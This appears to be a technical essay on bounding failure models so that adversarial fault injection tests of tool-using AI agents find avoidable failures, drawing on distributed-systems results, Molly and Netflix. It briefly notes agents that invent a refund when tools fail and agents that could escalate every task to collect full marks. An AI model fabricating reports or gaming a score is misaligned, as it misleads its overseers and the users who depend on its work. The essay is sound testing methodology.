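# Bounding the failure model so that adversarial fault search finds solvable failures

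## Failure models and unwinnable episodes

Fault injection tests a system by breaking parts of it on purpose and watching what the rest does. Engineers use it because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes this point about groups of language models that exchange messages. Fault injection is best established in distributed systems, where many machines work together by exchanging messages. Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering, which disturbs live services, often while customers are using them. Jepsen, a testing tool by Kyle Kingsbury, injects faults into databases to find cases where they return wrong answers.

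Testers now do the same to language-model agents, without having to break any hardware. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a payment service. *AgentCheck* (2026), for example, is a test bench that sits between an agent and its tools and changes the response that a tool call returns. This is a sensible place to inject faults because, as Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, whatever goes wrong inside a service can reach the calling program only as an error, a corrupted response or a delay (possibly an endless one).

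Someone still has to choose which faults to inject. A system with 30 places to inject a fault has over a billion combinations, and Alvaro and Tymon complain that only a few experts choose well. Adversarial fault search uses a program to choose instead. The program tries faults and receives a reward when the system fails, but the best way to get this reward is usually to break everything.

Suppose a customer-service agent must refund an order using three tools. L looks up the order by its number, S looks it up by the customer's email address, and R is the only tool that can pay the refund. An adversary that earns a point for each failed refund can succeed without knowing anything about the agent, by making all three tools return errors for the whole run. Every agent then fails, so the tester can't tell a good one from a bad one. The run is also useless for training, because reinforcement learning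 compares what different actions earned, and here they all earned zero.

Adversarial searches do drift toward failures that the system under test could not have avoided, and the clearest evidence comes from self-driving cars. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, studied a method that searches for the most likely way to make a simulated car fail by controlling nearby pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the standard reward produced 25 failures. In all 25, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it, which the car could not have prevented. Adding a bonus for failures unlike the earlier ones helped only partly. The search then found four cases where a car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian and six where the second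 car followed too closely, but in the other 15, pedestrians still walked into danger. Rewarding only failures in which the car had broken a formal set of driving rules worked better, in a simpler scene, but few agent tasks have a comparable set of rules.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the minimax adversary, a task designer rewarded only for making the agent score low. It builds mazes with goals that no agent can reach.

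In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a simulated collision avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the tested car had five metres of free space to the side or enough road ahead to stop. Only about 31% of collisions from PAFOT, an older genetic search, met this criterion. They guess that in PAFOT's most productive runs, the search learned to put another car right next to the tested one. They picked the thresholds by hand and call the result weak evidence. Whether a failure is avoidable also depends heavily on the system under test, as well as on the disturbance. When the tested car's target speed dropped from 60 to 48 mph, which by their formula cuts the stopping distance from about 57 metres to 37, the avoidable share of collisions from ChatScene, a method that writes scenarios with a language model, rose from 24% to 79%. PAFOT's share stayed at 31%, as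 one would expect if its cars start out too close for speed to matter.

### The parts of a failure model

The usual remedy is to list in advance what may go wrong, and this list is the failure model. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, define it formally as the set of runs that satisfy certain stated properties, and a designer may ignore any run outside the set. Calling a system "fault tolerant" is meaningful only relative to such a list. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson give the reason in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*: faults that are frequent or severe enough will overwhelm any protocol, so a designer can hope to tolerate at most a prescribed number of expected faults.

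A useful failure model has four parts: the kind of fault, how many, when, and for how long.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer rank the kinds of failure by destructiveness in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Under crash-stop, a machine follows its program correctly until it halts permanently. Under omission, it keeps running, but some of the messages it sends or should receive are lost. (The network can also lose messages without any machine being at fault.) A Byzantine machine can do anything, including sending different false messages to different peers. Many papers say "fail-stop" for crash-stop, but Sabel and Marzullo reserve that term for a much easier case, in which the surviving machines always eventually detect a crash and never raise a false alarm.

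An agent's tools can fail in similar ways. A tool can be unavailable, a request can get no answer, or a tool can return a well-formed but wrong record with no error message, which is a silent fault. *AgentCheck* has twelve fault types. Across five agent configurations, the average pass rate was between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for each type of tool-execution fault, but between 4.2 and 5.2 for data-quality faults.

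The natural way to limit the number of faults is a fault budget, the most faults the adversary may use in one run. Some agent tests set a rate instead. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault intensity of up to 0.5 at each eligible tool step. If that intensity is an independent chance of a fault at each step, then at 0.3 a five-step task has an 83% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 97% chance. Longer tasks therefore get harder for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill, and because a rate doesn't cap the number of faults, an unlucky run can lose every step.

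Testers can time a fault as exactly as they like. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), for example, injects a fault at one chosen step and nowhere else. Duration is the part people most often forget to state. A transient fault clears after a retry or a delay, while a permanent one lasts for the whole episode. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) intercepts the first call to the target tool, and a persistence setting determines what later calls return. Retrying is the right response to a transient fault but wastes calls under a permanent one, and the agent often can't tell which it has met from the first error message.

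### Safety and liveness

We can only say that a system failed if we have specified what it was supposed to do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) divides these requirements into two classes. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. The refund agent, for example, must never pay twice, pay the wrong amount, or report a refund that didn't go through. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as the customer getting the money. No finite part of a run can break a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

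The newsletter Computer Things gives the standard warning that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Disabling every tool is a hollow attack for the same reason, since it violates only liveness. The refund never arrives, but dead tools don't force the agent to pay the wrong amount or to lie about having paid. An agent that escalates, meaning it stops and reports that it cannot complete the task, has kept every safety property on the list. If the adversary were rewarded only for safety violations, it would gain nothing by disabling every tool unless the agent responded by inventing a refund, which a tester would very much want to know. By contrast, a tool that returns wrong data can lead even a careful agent to pay the wrong amount.

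Episodes in agent tests have a limit on calls, so "eventually" becomes something like "within 20 calls". By Alpern and Schneider's definition, that is a safety property, because a run that reaches the limit without succeeding has failed for good. A transient fault that outlasts the limit therefore does the same damage as a permanent one.

### What no protocol can do

Many theoretical results establish which demands become impossible under which faults. Most concern consensus, in which *n* machines each start with a value and all the working ones must settle on the same value. If they all started with the same value, they must choose it. Let *f* be the fault budget.

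The most famous threshold is for Byzantine faults, where *n* generals can tolerate *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, explains it with a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. One of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if a treacherous commander told him to, and then two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Three generals therefore can't tolerate one traitor. The result extends to larger armies because each of the three generals could simulate a third of the army,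 so a solution for 3*f* generals with *f* traitors would also give a solution for three with one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had reached the same bound earlier, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

Tolerating *f* crashes usually takes *n* = 2*f* + 1 machines. A machine can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the other *f* machines may have crashed. If *n* is only 2*f*, each half of the cluster may receive no messages from the other half, conclude that it has crashed, and decide alone. If the messages were merely slow, the two halves can end up with different decisions. With one more machine, any two groups of size *n* − *f* share a member, which prevents conflicting decisions.

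That argument leans on the messages being possibly slow. If everyone knows a firm limit on delays, silence past the limit proves a crash, and the threshold disappears. Dwork and colleagues set out how the requirement changes with the timing assumption:

| Kind of fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only from some point on | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-stop | any number of faults | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
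| Omission | any number of faults | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with unforgeable signatures | any number of faults | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | impossible |

The last column is the 1985 result of Fischer and colleagues. In an asynchronous system, messages can take arbitrarily long, and nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one. If even one machine may crash, no protocol can guarantee that the machines ever decide, however many there are. The proof treats message delivery as the adversary's move. It first shows that some starting position is undecided, meaning that both outcomes are still reachable. It then shows that from any undecided position, and for any waiting message, the adversary can deliver other messages first so that the position is still undecided after this one arrives. By repeating this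 forever, the adversary prevents any machine from deciding.

No machine crashes in the run that the proof constructs. Summaries usually leave this out, but I think it is the most telling detail for fault search.

Every machine keeps taking steps and every message eventually arrives, yet the adversary prevents consensus through delay alone, without using the one fault it is allowed. Limiting the number of faults is therefore not enough if delays are unbounded. The same paper also shows that consensus is possible when a majority of machines are alive and the dead ones were dead from the start, even though no machine knows in advance which ones are dead.

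Dwork and colleagues got around this problem in 1988 with partial synchrony. In one version, messages may arrive late or never until a moment unknown to the machines, called the global stabilization time, after which they arrive within a known limit. The protocol is always safe, meaning that two working machines never disagree however badly the network behaves, but it guarantees a decision only after the network stabilizes. In the basic version, every working machine has decided by 4(*n* + 1) rounds after that. Dwork and colleagues describe the arrangement as a game: the adversary names the delay limit, the designer writes a protocol for it, and the adversary then picks when the limit starts to hold. The protocol still reaches a decision because the adversary has to pick some moment. The limit only has to hold long enough for the protocol to finish. A test harness can do the same thing by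 ending the run with a quiet period in which it injects no new faults.

### Three meanings of "the agent cannot win"

People say that an agent "couldn't have won" an episode and mean quite different things by it.

An episode is unwinnable in the strict sense when no sequence of actions completes the task. For example, if R is down for the whole episode, the refund agent can look up the order but cannot refund the customer. The only good outcome in that case is for the agent to escalate.

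Sometimes a winning sequence exists, but only someone who knows the hidden fault could pick it reliably. Suppose L shows that the customer paid $60 and S shows $40. In one world L has a silent fault and the right refund is $40. In another S has the fault and the right refund is $60. Like Lieutenant 1, the agent sees the same evidence in both worlds, so any rule for choosing an amount will be wrong in at least one of them. Every fault has a winning sequence, but no single policy wins under every fault. An episode counts as solvable if at least one course of action open to the agent completes the task under the chosen faults. Both worlds meet this definition, which makes it fairly lenient toward the adversary.

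This case is a problem even for better-designed adversaries. One popular reward for them is regret, the best score achievable in an environment minus the agent's score there. In the two-record example, some regret always remains, however good the agent becomes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that an adversary rewarded for regret can end up offering only environments where the agent can't reduce its regret any further. The agent then stops learning, although it could still improve in other environments.

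Sometimes the agent misses a path that it could have found with the information it had. For example, L is down and the error message indicates this, but the agent calls L another fifteen times without ever trying S. *Hell or High Water* (2025) tested this kind of situation in a planning benchmark with over four thousand functions, some of which suddenly became unavailable. The agents often failed to pursue another route, even when the benchmark artificially narrowed the search. Fault search should look for these failures, because a better agent would have avoided them.

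A failed run looks much the same from outside in all three cases, so a tester needs extra evidence to tell them apart. *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault only where the same agent configuration has first solved the task without one, which rules out lack of skill at the original task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* kept only tasks with a known, executable solution, among other filters, which left 312 of 400 candidates. Both checks are useful, but they cover only the task before the fault. The refund task also has a known solution, but that solution stops working as soon as R goes down. According to *AutoGym* (2026), existing generators typically write the task before even establishing that the environment contains a valid solution path.

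### Why a budget of one is not enough

The refund agent is small enough to check by hand. It succeeds if L or S works, and R works. With permanent faults that make a tool return errors, there are three ways to spend a budget of one:

| Permanent fault on | Path left | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| L | S, then R | yes |
| S | L, then R | yes |
| R | none | no |

An adversary rewarded for failure will find R within three tries and then choose it every time. Lowering the budget doesn't help, because the only lower budget is zero.

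The consensus thresholds can use a simple count because the machines are interchangeable, so any *f* crashes out of 2*f* + 1 machines leave a majority. An agent's tools do different jobs, so the number of faults it can tolerate depends on the smallest set of faults that cuts every path to the goal. Here that set is R alone. If the agent had a second, independent refund tool, the smallest cut would have two members, and a budget of one fault would guarantee a path. Limiting how long the fault lasts can also make the episode solvable. If the fault on R clears after two failed calls and the agent is allowed 20 calls, it can reach the goal with the original three tools by retrying.

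## Molly: a fault budget agreed before the search

A simple way to keep an adversary from breaking everything is to decide which faults it may cause before the search starts. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) describes Molly, a program built on this principle that searches for combinations of lost messages and crashed machines that make a distributed protocol fail.

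*Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) presents the search as a match between a programmer and an adversary. Before the first round, the two agree on a correctness rule, the program's inputs and a failure model. The programmer submits a program, which runs once without faults. The adversary studies that run and picks a set of faults that the failure model allows, and the program runs again with them. If the run breaks the correctness rule, the programmer loses the round and may come back with a better program. Otherwise the adversary tries another set. The programmer wins when the adversary has no allowed sets left.

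Molly plays the adversary and a person plays the programmer. (Alvaro's research group, Disorderly Labs, later built a debugger that can also propose some of the repairs.)

### Three numbers that bound the search

Molly's failure model consists of three whole numbers. EOT, for "end of time", is the length of the run in rounds of message sending. EFF, for "end of finite failures", is the last round in which the adversary may drop messages. Crashes is the largest number of machines that may halt for good. Under the specification ⟨6, 4, 1⟩, a run lasts six rounds, and the adversary may drop any messages in rounds 1 to 4 and crash at most one machine.

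EFF has to come before EOT because an adversary that could drop messages until the end would drop all of them, and every protocol that relies on messages would fail. Alvaro defends the restriction by pointing out that real networks rarely lose messages forever. They lose messages for a while, recover, and later start losing them again. The adversary can't drop messages after EFF, so a protocol that has kept retrying can catch up in the remaining rounds. Under ⟨6, 4, 1⟩, a message sent in round 5 is sure to arrive in round 6 if the machines at both ends are alive.

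The quiet period applies only to lost messages. A machine may still crash after EFF, and setting EFF to zero limits the adversary to crashes.

A quiet period can also be too short. A protocol that needs three rounds to detect a loss, resend and confirm will look broken if it gets only one. Molly therefore normally sets EFF and EOT itself by a sweep. It starts with EFF at zero and lengthens the run until the protocol does something useful, then raises EFF step by step. When a violation appears, Molly lengthens the run again to give the protocol time to recover. If EFF reaches EOT − 1 without a violation, Molly raises both by one, and the sweep continues until the user's time limit expires.

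The refund agent from the previous section shows how long the quiet period has to be. Its limit of 20 calls corresponds to EOT. Suppose that any tool may return errors up to call EFF and that all tools work afterwards. If EFF is 19, the agent has one dependable call left, which is enough only if it has already looked up the order. If EFF is 18, it can look up the order and pay the refund even if every earlier call failed. The quiet period must include at least as many calls as the agent needs to reach the goal from the worst state the faults can leave it in. Even then, an agent that sensibly escalates after ten failed calls will never reach the quiet period, because it cannot know that one is coming.

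### Discarding hollow victories

Molly's correctness rules have the form "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition must hold". The rule for broadcast is that if any surviving machine has recorded a message, every surviving machine has recorded it. A run breaks the rule only when the precondition is true and the postcondition is false. When the precondition is false, the run counts as vacuously correct, so the adversary has not found a failure.

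This rules out two trivial ways for the adversary to win. Crashing the sender before it sends anything isn't a violation, because no surviving machine has the message and the precondition is false. Crashing a receiver so that it never records the message isn't one either, because the rule covers only survivors. Molly doesn't simulate such cases. It skips any set of faults that would make the precondition fail along with the postcondition.

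A program can also satisfy a rule by never meeting its precondition. One of Alvaro's rules for a message queue is that if the client has received an acknowledgement for a write, then some surviving machine has stored it. A queue that never acknowledges anything satisfies this rule, just as a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For protocols that commit transactions, Alvaro therefore adds a rule that a program can't satisfy by doing nothing: if someone starts a transaction, then all the machines taking part reach a decision.

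The refund agent's tester has to make the same choice. The property "If the agent reports a refund, the customer has received the right amount" discards every run in which the agent escalates. "If the customer asks for a refund, the customer gets it" keeps those runs, so an adversary can go back to disabling the payment tool R. Most of the argument about which defeats are fair is about which precondition to use.

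### A match over broadcast

In Alvaro's example match, machine A has to get one message to machines B and C. The adversary may drop messages in rounds 1 and 2 and may crash one machine.

In the programmer's first attempt, A sends the message once. The adversary drops the copy addressed to B and wins.

In the second attempt, A keeps resending. Dropping messages alone no longer works, because A will send again in round 3, when the adversary is not allowed to interfere. But every copy still comes from A. The adversary lets C receive the message, drops the copy for B and then crashes A, so B never gets it.

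In the third attempt, every machine that has the message keeps sending it to all the others. The adversary has no winning move now, and it can work this out from the fault-free run alone. The result also shows that the first two rounds were fair, since a program exists that survives everything the agreement allows. Molly does not establish this in general. The agreement limits the adversary, but it is up to the players to agree on something that a program can survive. (The simulators of FoundationDB and TigerBeetle, two databases, go further and keep the cluster recoverable while a run is in progress.)

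Resending forever is wasteful, so in the fourth attempt machines stop once they receive an acknowledgement. This program looks fragile in a fault-free run because it hardly ever resends. But when the adversary drops the copies on their way to B, no acknowledgements come back, so the machines resend. Each failed attack reveals another way for the message to arrive, until the adversary has no faults left to try.

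In the last round, the programmer submits a well-known broadcast protocol in which each machine passes a message on to all the others the first time it receives it. The protocol is correct when machines can crash but the network loses no messages. Under the agreed model, the adversary drops A's message to B, then drops the copies that C passes on, and wins without crashing any machine. Alvaro calls it a common error to put a correct component in an environment that breaks the assumptions of its proof.

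### From one good run to a set of faults

Molly chooses its faults by working backwards from a successful outcome. It starts with a fault-free run and extracts the outcome's lineage, the record of the messages and computing steps that led to it. Molly's users write their programs in Dedalus, a logic language. A Dedalus program is a set of if-then rules, so lineage is easy to extract by logging which facts each rule used. Whether one machine can reach another in a given round is also a fact in a table. Molly drops a message by deleting one entry from this table, and crashes a machine by deleting all of that machine's entries from some round onwards.

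The lineage usually contains several derivations, each of which is enough to produce the outcome without the others. To break one derivation, it suffices to remove any one message it used, so Molly joins the possible faults with "or". To prevent the outcome, the adversary has to break every derivation, so Molly joins these groups with "and". Suppose that machine *c* can learn something from *a* in round 2 or from *b* in round 1. The formula is then

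(*a*'s message is lost, or *a* has crashed) and (*b*'s message is lost, or *b* has crashed).

Molly adds the agreed limits to the formula, so that no messages are lost after EFF and there are no more than the permitted number of crashes. It then gives the formula to a SAT solver, a program that finds values making a logical formula true. If there are none, no permitted set of faults can prevent the outcome. Any solution is a set of faults worth trying, so Molly reruns the program under test with those faults. If the outcome disappears, this confirms a bug. If the program reaches the outcome in a new way, Molly adds the new derivation to the formula and solves again.

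The refund task is small enough to follow through. The lookup tools are L and S, and let each letter stand for "this tool is down for the whole episode". In the fault-free run, the agent calls L and then R, so the formula is (L or R). The solver proposes {L} and {R}. With L down, the agent switches to S and still pays the refund, which reveals a second derivation. The formula becomes

(L or R) and (S or R),

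and the smallest sets that satisfy it are {R} and {L, S}. These are the minimal cutting sets. With a budget of one permanent fault, only {R} is left, and Molly would report it as a counterexample.

Both cutting sets make the episode unwinnable. This agent uses every available route, so any set of faults that defeats it also defeats every other agent. A worse agent that never tries S fails when L goes down, and Molly reports {L}, which is the kind of failure a tester wants to find. But Molly also reports {R} for this agent, and the output doesn't distinguish the two. As an agent improves, the useful counterexamples disappear, leaving only the unwinnable ones.

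A tester who knows all the routes could fix this with the same solver by adding the condition that R works and at least one of L and S works. Molly already gives the solver similar conditions for EFF and the number of crashes. With that condition added, the only sets of faults still allowed would be {L} and {S}, and the agent could survive either. However, someone has to list the routes, which is easy with three tools but impractical with several thousand.

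Alvaro proves that the method is complete within its bounds. For every minimal set of faults that prevents the outcome, Molly returns a set that contains it. The proof requires the program to be deterministic, meaning that the same faults always have the same effect. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may survive a fault in one run and fail under it in the next. The lineage also has to account for things that did not happen. For example, a machine may resend a message because no acknowledgement came, but a record of events doesn't explain why the acknowledgement is missing. Molly can ignore missing messages, which is quick but may miss bugs, or it can treat everything that might have affected a missing message as a possible cause.

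### Bugs, guarantees and random search

Alvaro tried Molly on 14 protocols and found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, Molly certified that no violation exists up to a certain depth. The next table lists the buggy programs with the smallest specification that exposed each bug. It also gives figures for a random search over the same bounded space of faults, averaged over 25 trials.

| Program | ⟨EOT, EFF, Crashes⟩ | Possible fault combinations | Runs needed, random search | Runs needed, Molly |
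|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, one attempt | ⟨4, 2, 0⟩ | 4,100 | 4 | 2 |
| Broadcast, sender retries | ⟨4, 2, 1⟩ | 40,700 | 75 | 3 |
| Broadcast, well-known protocol | ⟨5, 3, 0⟩ | 262,000 | 116 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | ⟨5, 0, 1⟩ | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit with a termination protocol | ⟨8, 0, 1⟩ | 36 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-phase commit | ⟨9, 7, 1⟩ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 55 |
| Kafka replication | ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,183 | 38 |

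Random search found all these bugs, and on three-phase commit it needed fewer runs than Molly. Alvaro takes this as evidence of how much the simplified failure model helps by itself. This is encouraging for someone who wants to test agents, because a good failure model is much easier to copy than Molly's solver.

The commit protocols show how Molly's verdict depends on the fault budget. In two-phase commit, a coordinator collects votes from several machines on whether they can commit a transaction, then announces the result. Molly crashes the coordinator after the votes arrive but before the announcement. The other machines are then stuck holding locks because they have not received the result. An extension lets them request the result from one another, but Molly finds a run in which none of them has it.

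Three-phase commit adds another round of messages and lets each machine decide on its own after a timeout. If machines can only crash and the network is reliable and prompt, the protocol never gets stuck. The failure of two-phase commit was therefore avoidable when the specification allowed one crash and no lost messages. When Molly may also drop messages, three-phase commit can leave machines with opposite decisions. One machine votes to commit and then crashes. The coordinator detects the crash and decides to abort, but Molly drops its messages to the remaining two machines, which treat the coordinator as crashed and commit. Alvaro considers this arguably worse than getting stuck. A transaction that hangs may still finish later, but these machines have already acted on their decisions.

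The Kafka bug requires both a network split and a crash. Kafka is a message queue that keeps copies of its data on several machines, and a separate service, ZooKeeper, maintains the list of copies that are up to date. A brief network split cuts two of three replicas off from the leader and ZooKeeper, so they drop off the list and only the leader remains. The leader accepts a write, acknowledges it without waiting for another replica and then crashes, which loses the write. With three replicas, users could expect their data to survive one crash. Kingsbury had already found this bug by hand, and Alvaro had a fair idea of where the problem lay when he wrote an 18-line model of Kafka. Molly therefore reproduced a known bug, which is less impressive than discovering a new one.

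Molly saves the most work on programs that have no bug, because random search can never prove that a bug is absent and exhaustive search would take too long. For Flux, a protocol that keeps two copies of a data stream synchronized, Molly ruled out all 6.2 × 10⁷⁶ combinations of faults with 187 runs. The third broadcast program took 11 runs to cover 8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The version with acknowledgements needed 673 runs for a smaller space of 3 × 10¹³, because a fault-free run reveals little of its redundancy.

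### What a bounded guarantee is worth

Molly's certificate for Flux covers runs of up to 22 rounds with message loss until round 21, using the inputs and arrangement of machines that Alvaro supplied. A bug that needs a 23rd round or a different input could still exist.

The failure model also excludes several classes of failure. Messages that arrive do so in a fixed order, so Molly can't find bugs that depend on reordering. Crashed machines never restart, so it can't find bugs in the code that recovers a machine after it has lost part of its memory. No machine sends false data, so the model has no counterpart to a silent fault in an agent's tools.

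Alvaro made the first of these omissions deliberately, to keep the number of runs manageable, and acknowledges the resulting limitation. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that delay alone can stop a consensus protocol from ever deciding, and an adversary that can't delay messages will miss this failure. When Molly finds no counterexample for Paxos, a widely used consensus protocol, the result supports the claim that its machines never disagree but doesn't show that they always reach a decision.

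Disorderly Labs used the method on a data replication protocol at the software company Elastic while the protocol was still changing. It warns that a verification tool's guarantees may no longer hold after programmers add features. The same would apply to an agent after every change to its model, prompt or tools.

Even so, a bounded guarantee is much better than the usual outcome of fault injection, because it specifies precisely what the search has ruled out. Usually, all we learn is that someone tried a number of faults and nothing broke. The guarantee's practical value depends on whether real failures fit inside small bounds.

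### Do real failures fit in a small budget?

Yuan, Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence on this in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014). They took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used data storage and processing systems, and worked out the smallest sequence of events that would trigger each one.

A single event was enough to cause 23% of the failures, two events another 50% and three another 17%, so 90% needed at most three. Although most of the failures came from much larger clusters, 98% will occur on three machines or fewer. So far, these figures support small budgets.

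Most of the events are not faults, though. The most common was starting a service, which 58% of the failures required, followed by a client writing data, at 32%. An unreachable machine was necessary in only 24% of the cases and corrupted data in 3%. Even on a generous count, more than half of the failures involved no fault of the kind that Molly injects. A fault budget of one or two would probably have been enough for most of the rest, but only if the system was performing the necessary operations when the faults occurred. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one. Molly takes its inputs as given, so it could miss many of these failures however large its budget. An agent tester who spends weeks on a clever adversary but runs it on only ten tasks may miss failures for the same reason.

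Nondeterminism is a smaller problem than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures always occur once the right events happen in the right order. About half of the others depended on the timing of an input relative to some internal step, and most of the rest came from threads interfering with each other.

The sample probably makes failures look simpler than they are. Developers had confirmed every failure in it, and they are less likely to confirm one that takes nine events in a particular order. But these systems had already been heavily tested, which would have removed some of the simplest bugs.

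Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it badly. One cluster of 4,000 machines went down because the error-handling code contained only a log entry and a "TODO" comment. Yuan and colleagues conclude that testers may do better to start from the error-handling code and construct a situation that reaches it, instead of injecting faults at random. This resembles Molly's backward reasoning, except that Molly starts from a success.

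### Netflix: learning the fallbacks

Netflix could not use Molly unmodified because its services were not written in Dedalus, there were too many to translate, and some of the code belonged to partners who did not always share the source. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how they adapted the method.

They used call graphs, which Netflix was already recording, instead of lineage. A call graph shows which services helped answer a request. It is much coarser than Molly's lineage, and it hides redundancy because it omits unused fallbacks. If the ratings service answers normally, for example, the graph doesn't show that a fallback service could have supplied default ratings. Taken at face value, the graph implies that losing any one service would break the request, so the search is left with every possible combination of failures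 to try.

They solved this by learning about the fallbacks from failed attacks. In one experiment, they disabled a cache that holds the lists of films shown to a user at login. The request still succeeded, and its new call graph included a group of other services that had compiled the lists from scratch. The search program added this alternative to its model, and from then on, whenever it disabled the cache, it also disabled something in that group. The refund example works the same way, where L corresponds to the cache and S to the group of services.

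Checking whether a fault had broken something was harder than in a simulation. Netflix had no full-scale copy of its system to experiment on, so the tests ran on live customer traffic, and no one could replay a request exactly. Alvaro and colleagues grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated requests in the same group as repeats of one another. They used reports from customers' devices to detect failures, because some services returned a success code while the customer saw an error. Some faults also disabled the reporting, so they counted missing reports as failures.

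Each experiment affected several requests and counted as finding a bug only if more than 75% of them failed. This is a sensible way to filter out unrelated errors, but it can miss faults that cause failures only some of the time. Suppose a fault makes an agent fail 60% of the time, and a tester runs it ten times. The threshold requires at least eight failures, which would happen only about one time in six. For agents, it would be better to compare the failure rate with the fault to the rate on the same task without it.

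The main case study was App Boot, the request that loads the Netflix application and a member's first list of videos. It involves about 100 services, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of failures. According to its own model, the search covered this space in just under 200 experiments. It found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from streaming, several of which needed more than one fault at once. Slides from an earlier talk, *Monkeys in Lab Coats* by Alvaro and Andrus, give six bugs for the same case study, so the lower figure that sometimes circulates is probably an older count.

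"Covered" is a weaker claim here than it is for Molly, because the call graphs are coarse, they vary with factors such as what a cache holds, and the services change constantly. Molly's completeness proof therefore does not apply here, though the 11 bugs are real.

### Faults on a service with no fallback

A search like this eventually reaches a service that nothing can replace. R is one such service in the refund task, and Netflix has a minimum set of services that streaming video requires. Whether it is fair to disable such a service depends on who is supposed to respond to the failure.

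In Alvaro's match, the programmer may rewrite the program between rounds. If the message to B depends on A alone, the programmer can make the other machines send it too, so a missing fallback is a legitimate finding. Netflix engineers who learn that a service is a single point of failure can likewise build a substitute. But an agent can't build a second refund tool during an episode, so the set {R} is useful to whoever chose the agent's tools but is a poor test of the agent.

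The fault becomes fair to the agent if it ends at EFF, because a retry can then succeed. In Molly's terms, faults on tools without a substitute would count as lost messages. Permanent outages, which Molly treats as crashes, would be allowed only for tools that have a substitute.

A permanent fault on R can also be fair if the tester accepts a lesser outcome. Netflix treats a page with default ratings as a success, although it is slightly worse for the customer. For the refund agent, the lesser outcome is to escalate to a human. If H is a working channel to that human, the minimal cutting sets change from {R} and {L, S} to {R, H} and {L, S, H}, so no single fault can defeat the agent. The tester then has to score escalation below a completed refund whenever a route to the refund was still open, because otherwise the agent could hand over every task and still get full marks.

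## FoundationDB and TigerBeetle: simulators that keep the cluster recoverable

The players fix Molly's fault budget before the run, so it can't account for what the faults hit. A cluster can survive two crashes if other machines hold copies of the same data, but not if the two crashed machines held the only copies. The simulators for FoundationDB and TigerBeetle, which are distributed databases, check the cluster itself. They inject many random faults but hold back any that would leave the cluster unable to recover.

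### A whole cluster in one process

Both databases use deterministic simulation testing. A distributed system normally behaves a little differently on every run, because message delays, disk timings and thread scheduling vary. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) explains how its simulator, the VOPR, removes this variation. The VOPR runs the real database code for every machine inside a single process, with simulated versions of the network, the disks and the clock. All random choices come from one generator, so its starting number, the seed, determines the whole run, including every fault. If the database loses a record in the run with seed 4217, a programmer can add logging and reproduce the same loss by running that seed again.

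Simulated time also makes the runs fast, because the simulator can move the clock straight to the next event when every machine is waiting. According to TigerBeetle's documentation, the VOPR runs at 1,000 times normal speed, around the clock, on 1,024 cores. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimates the total so far at the equivalent of about a trillion CPU-hours.

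The drawback is that programmers have to design the database for simulation from the start. FoundationDB's developers wrote their own programming language, Flow, partly for this purpose, and TigerBeetle's developers largely avoid multithreading. An agent's tools are much easier to simulate than a database, but a seed that controls only the tools doesn't determine what the language model does. The replay diverges from the original run as soon as the model makes a different tool call.

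### FoundationDB's kill check

The code in FoundationDB's *sim2.cpp* determines whether a test may destroy a machine. A test can request damage such as halting the machine permanently, making its disk fail, or rebooting it with its files deleted.

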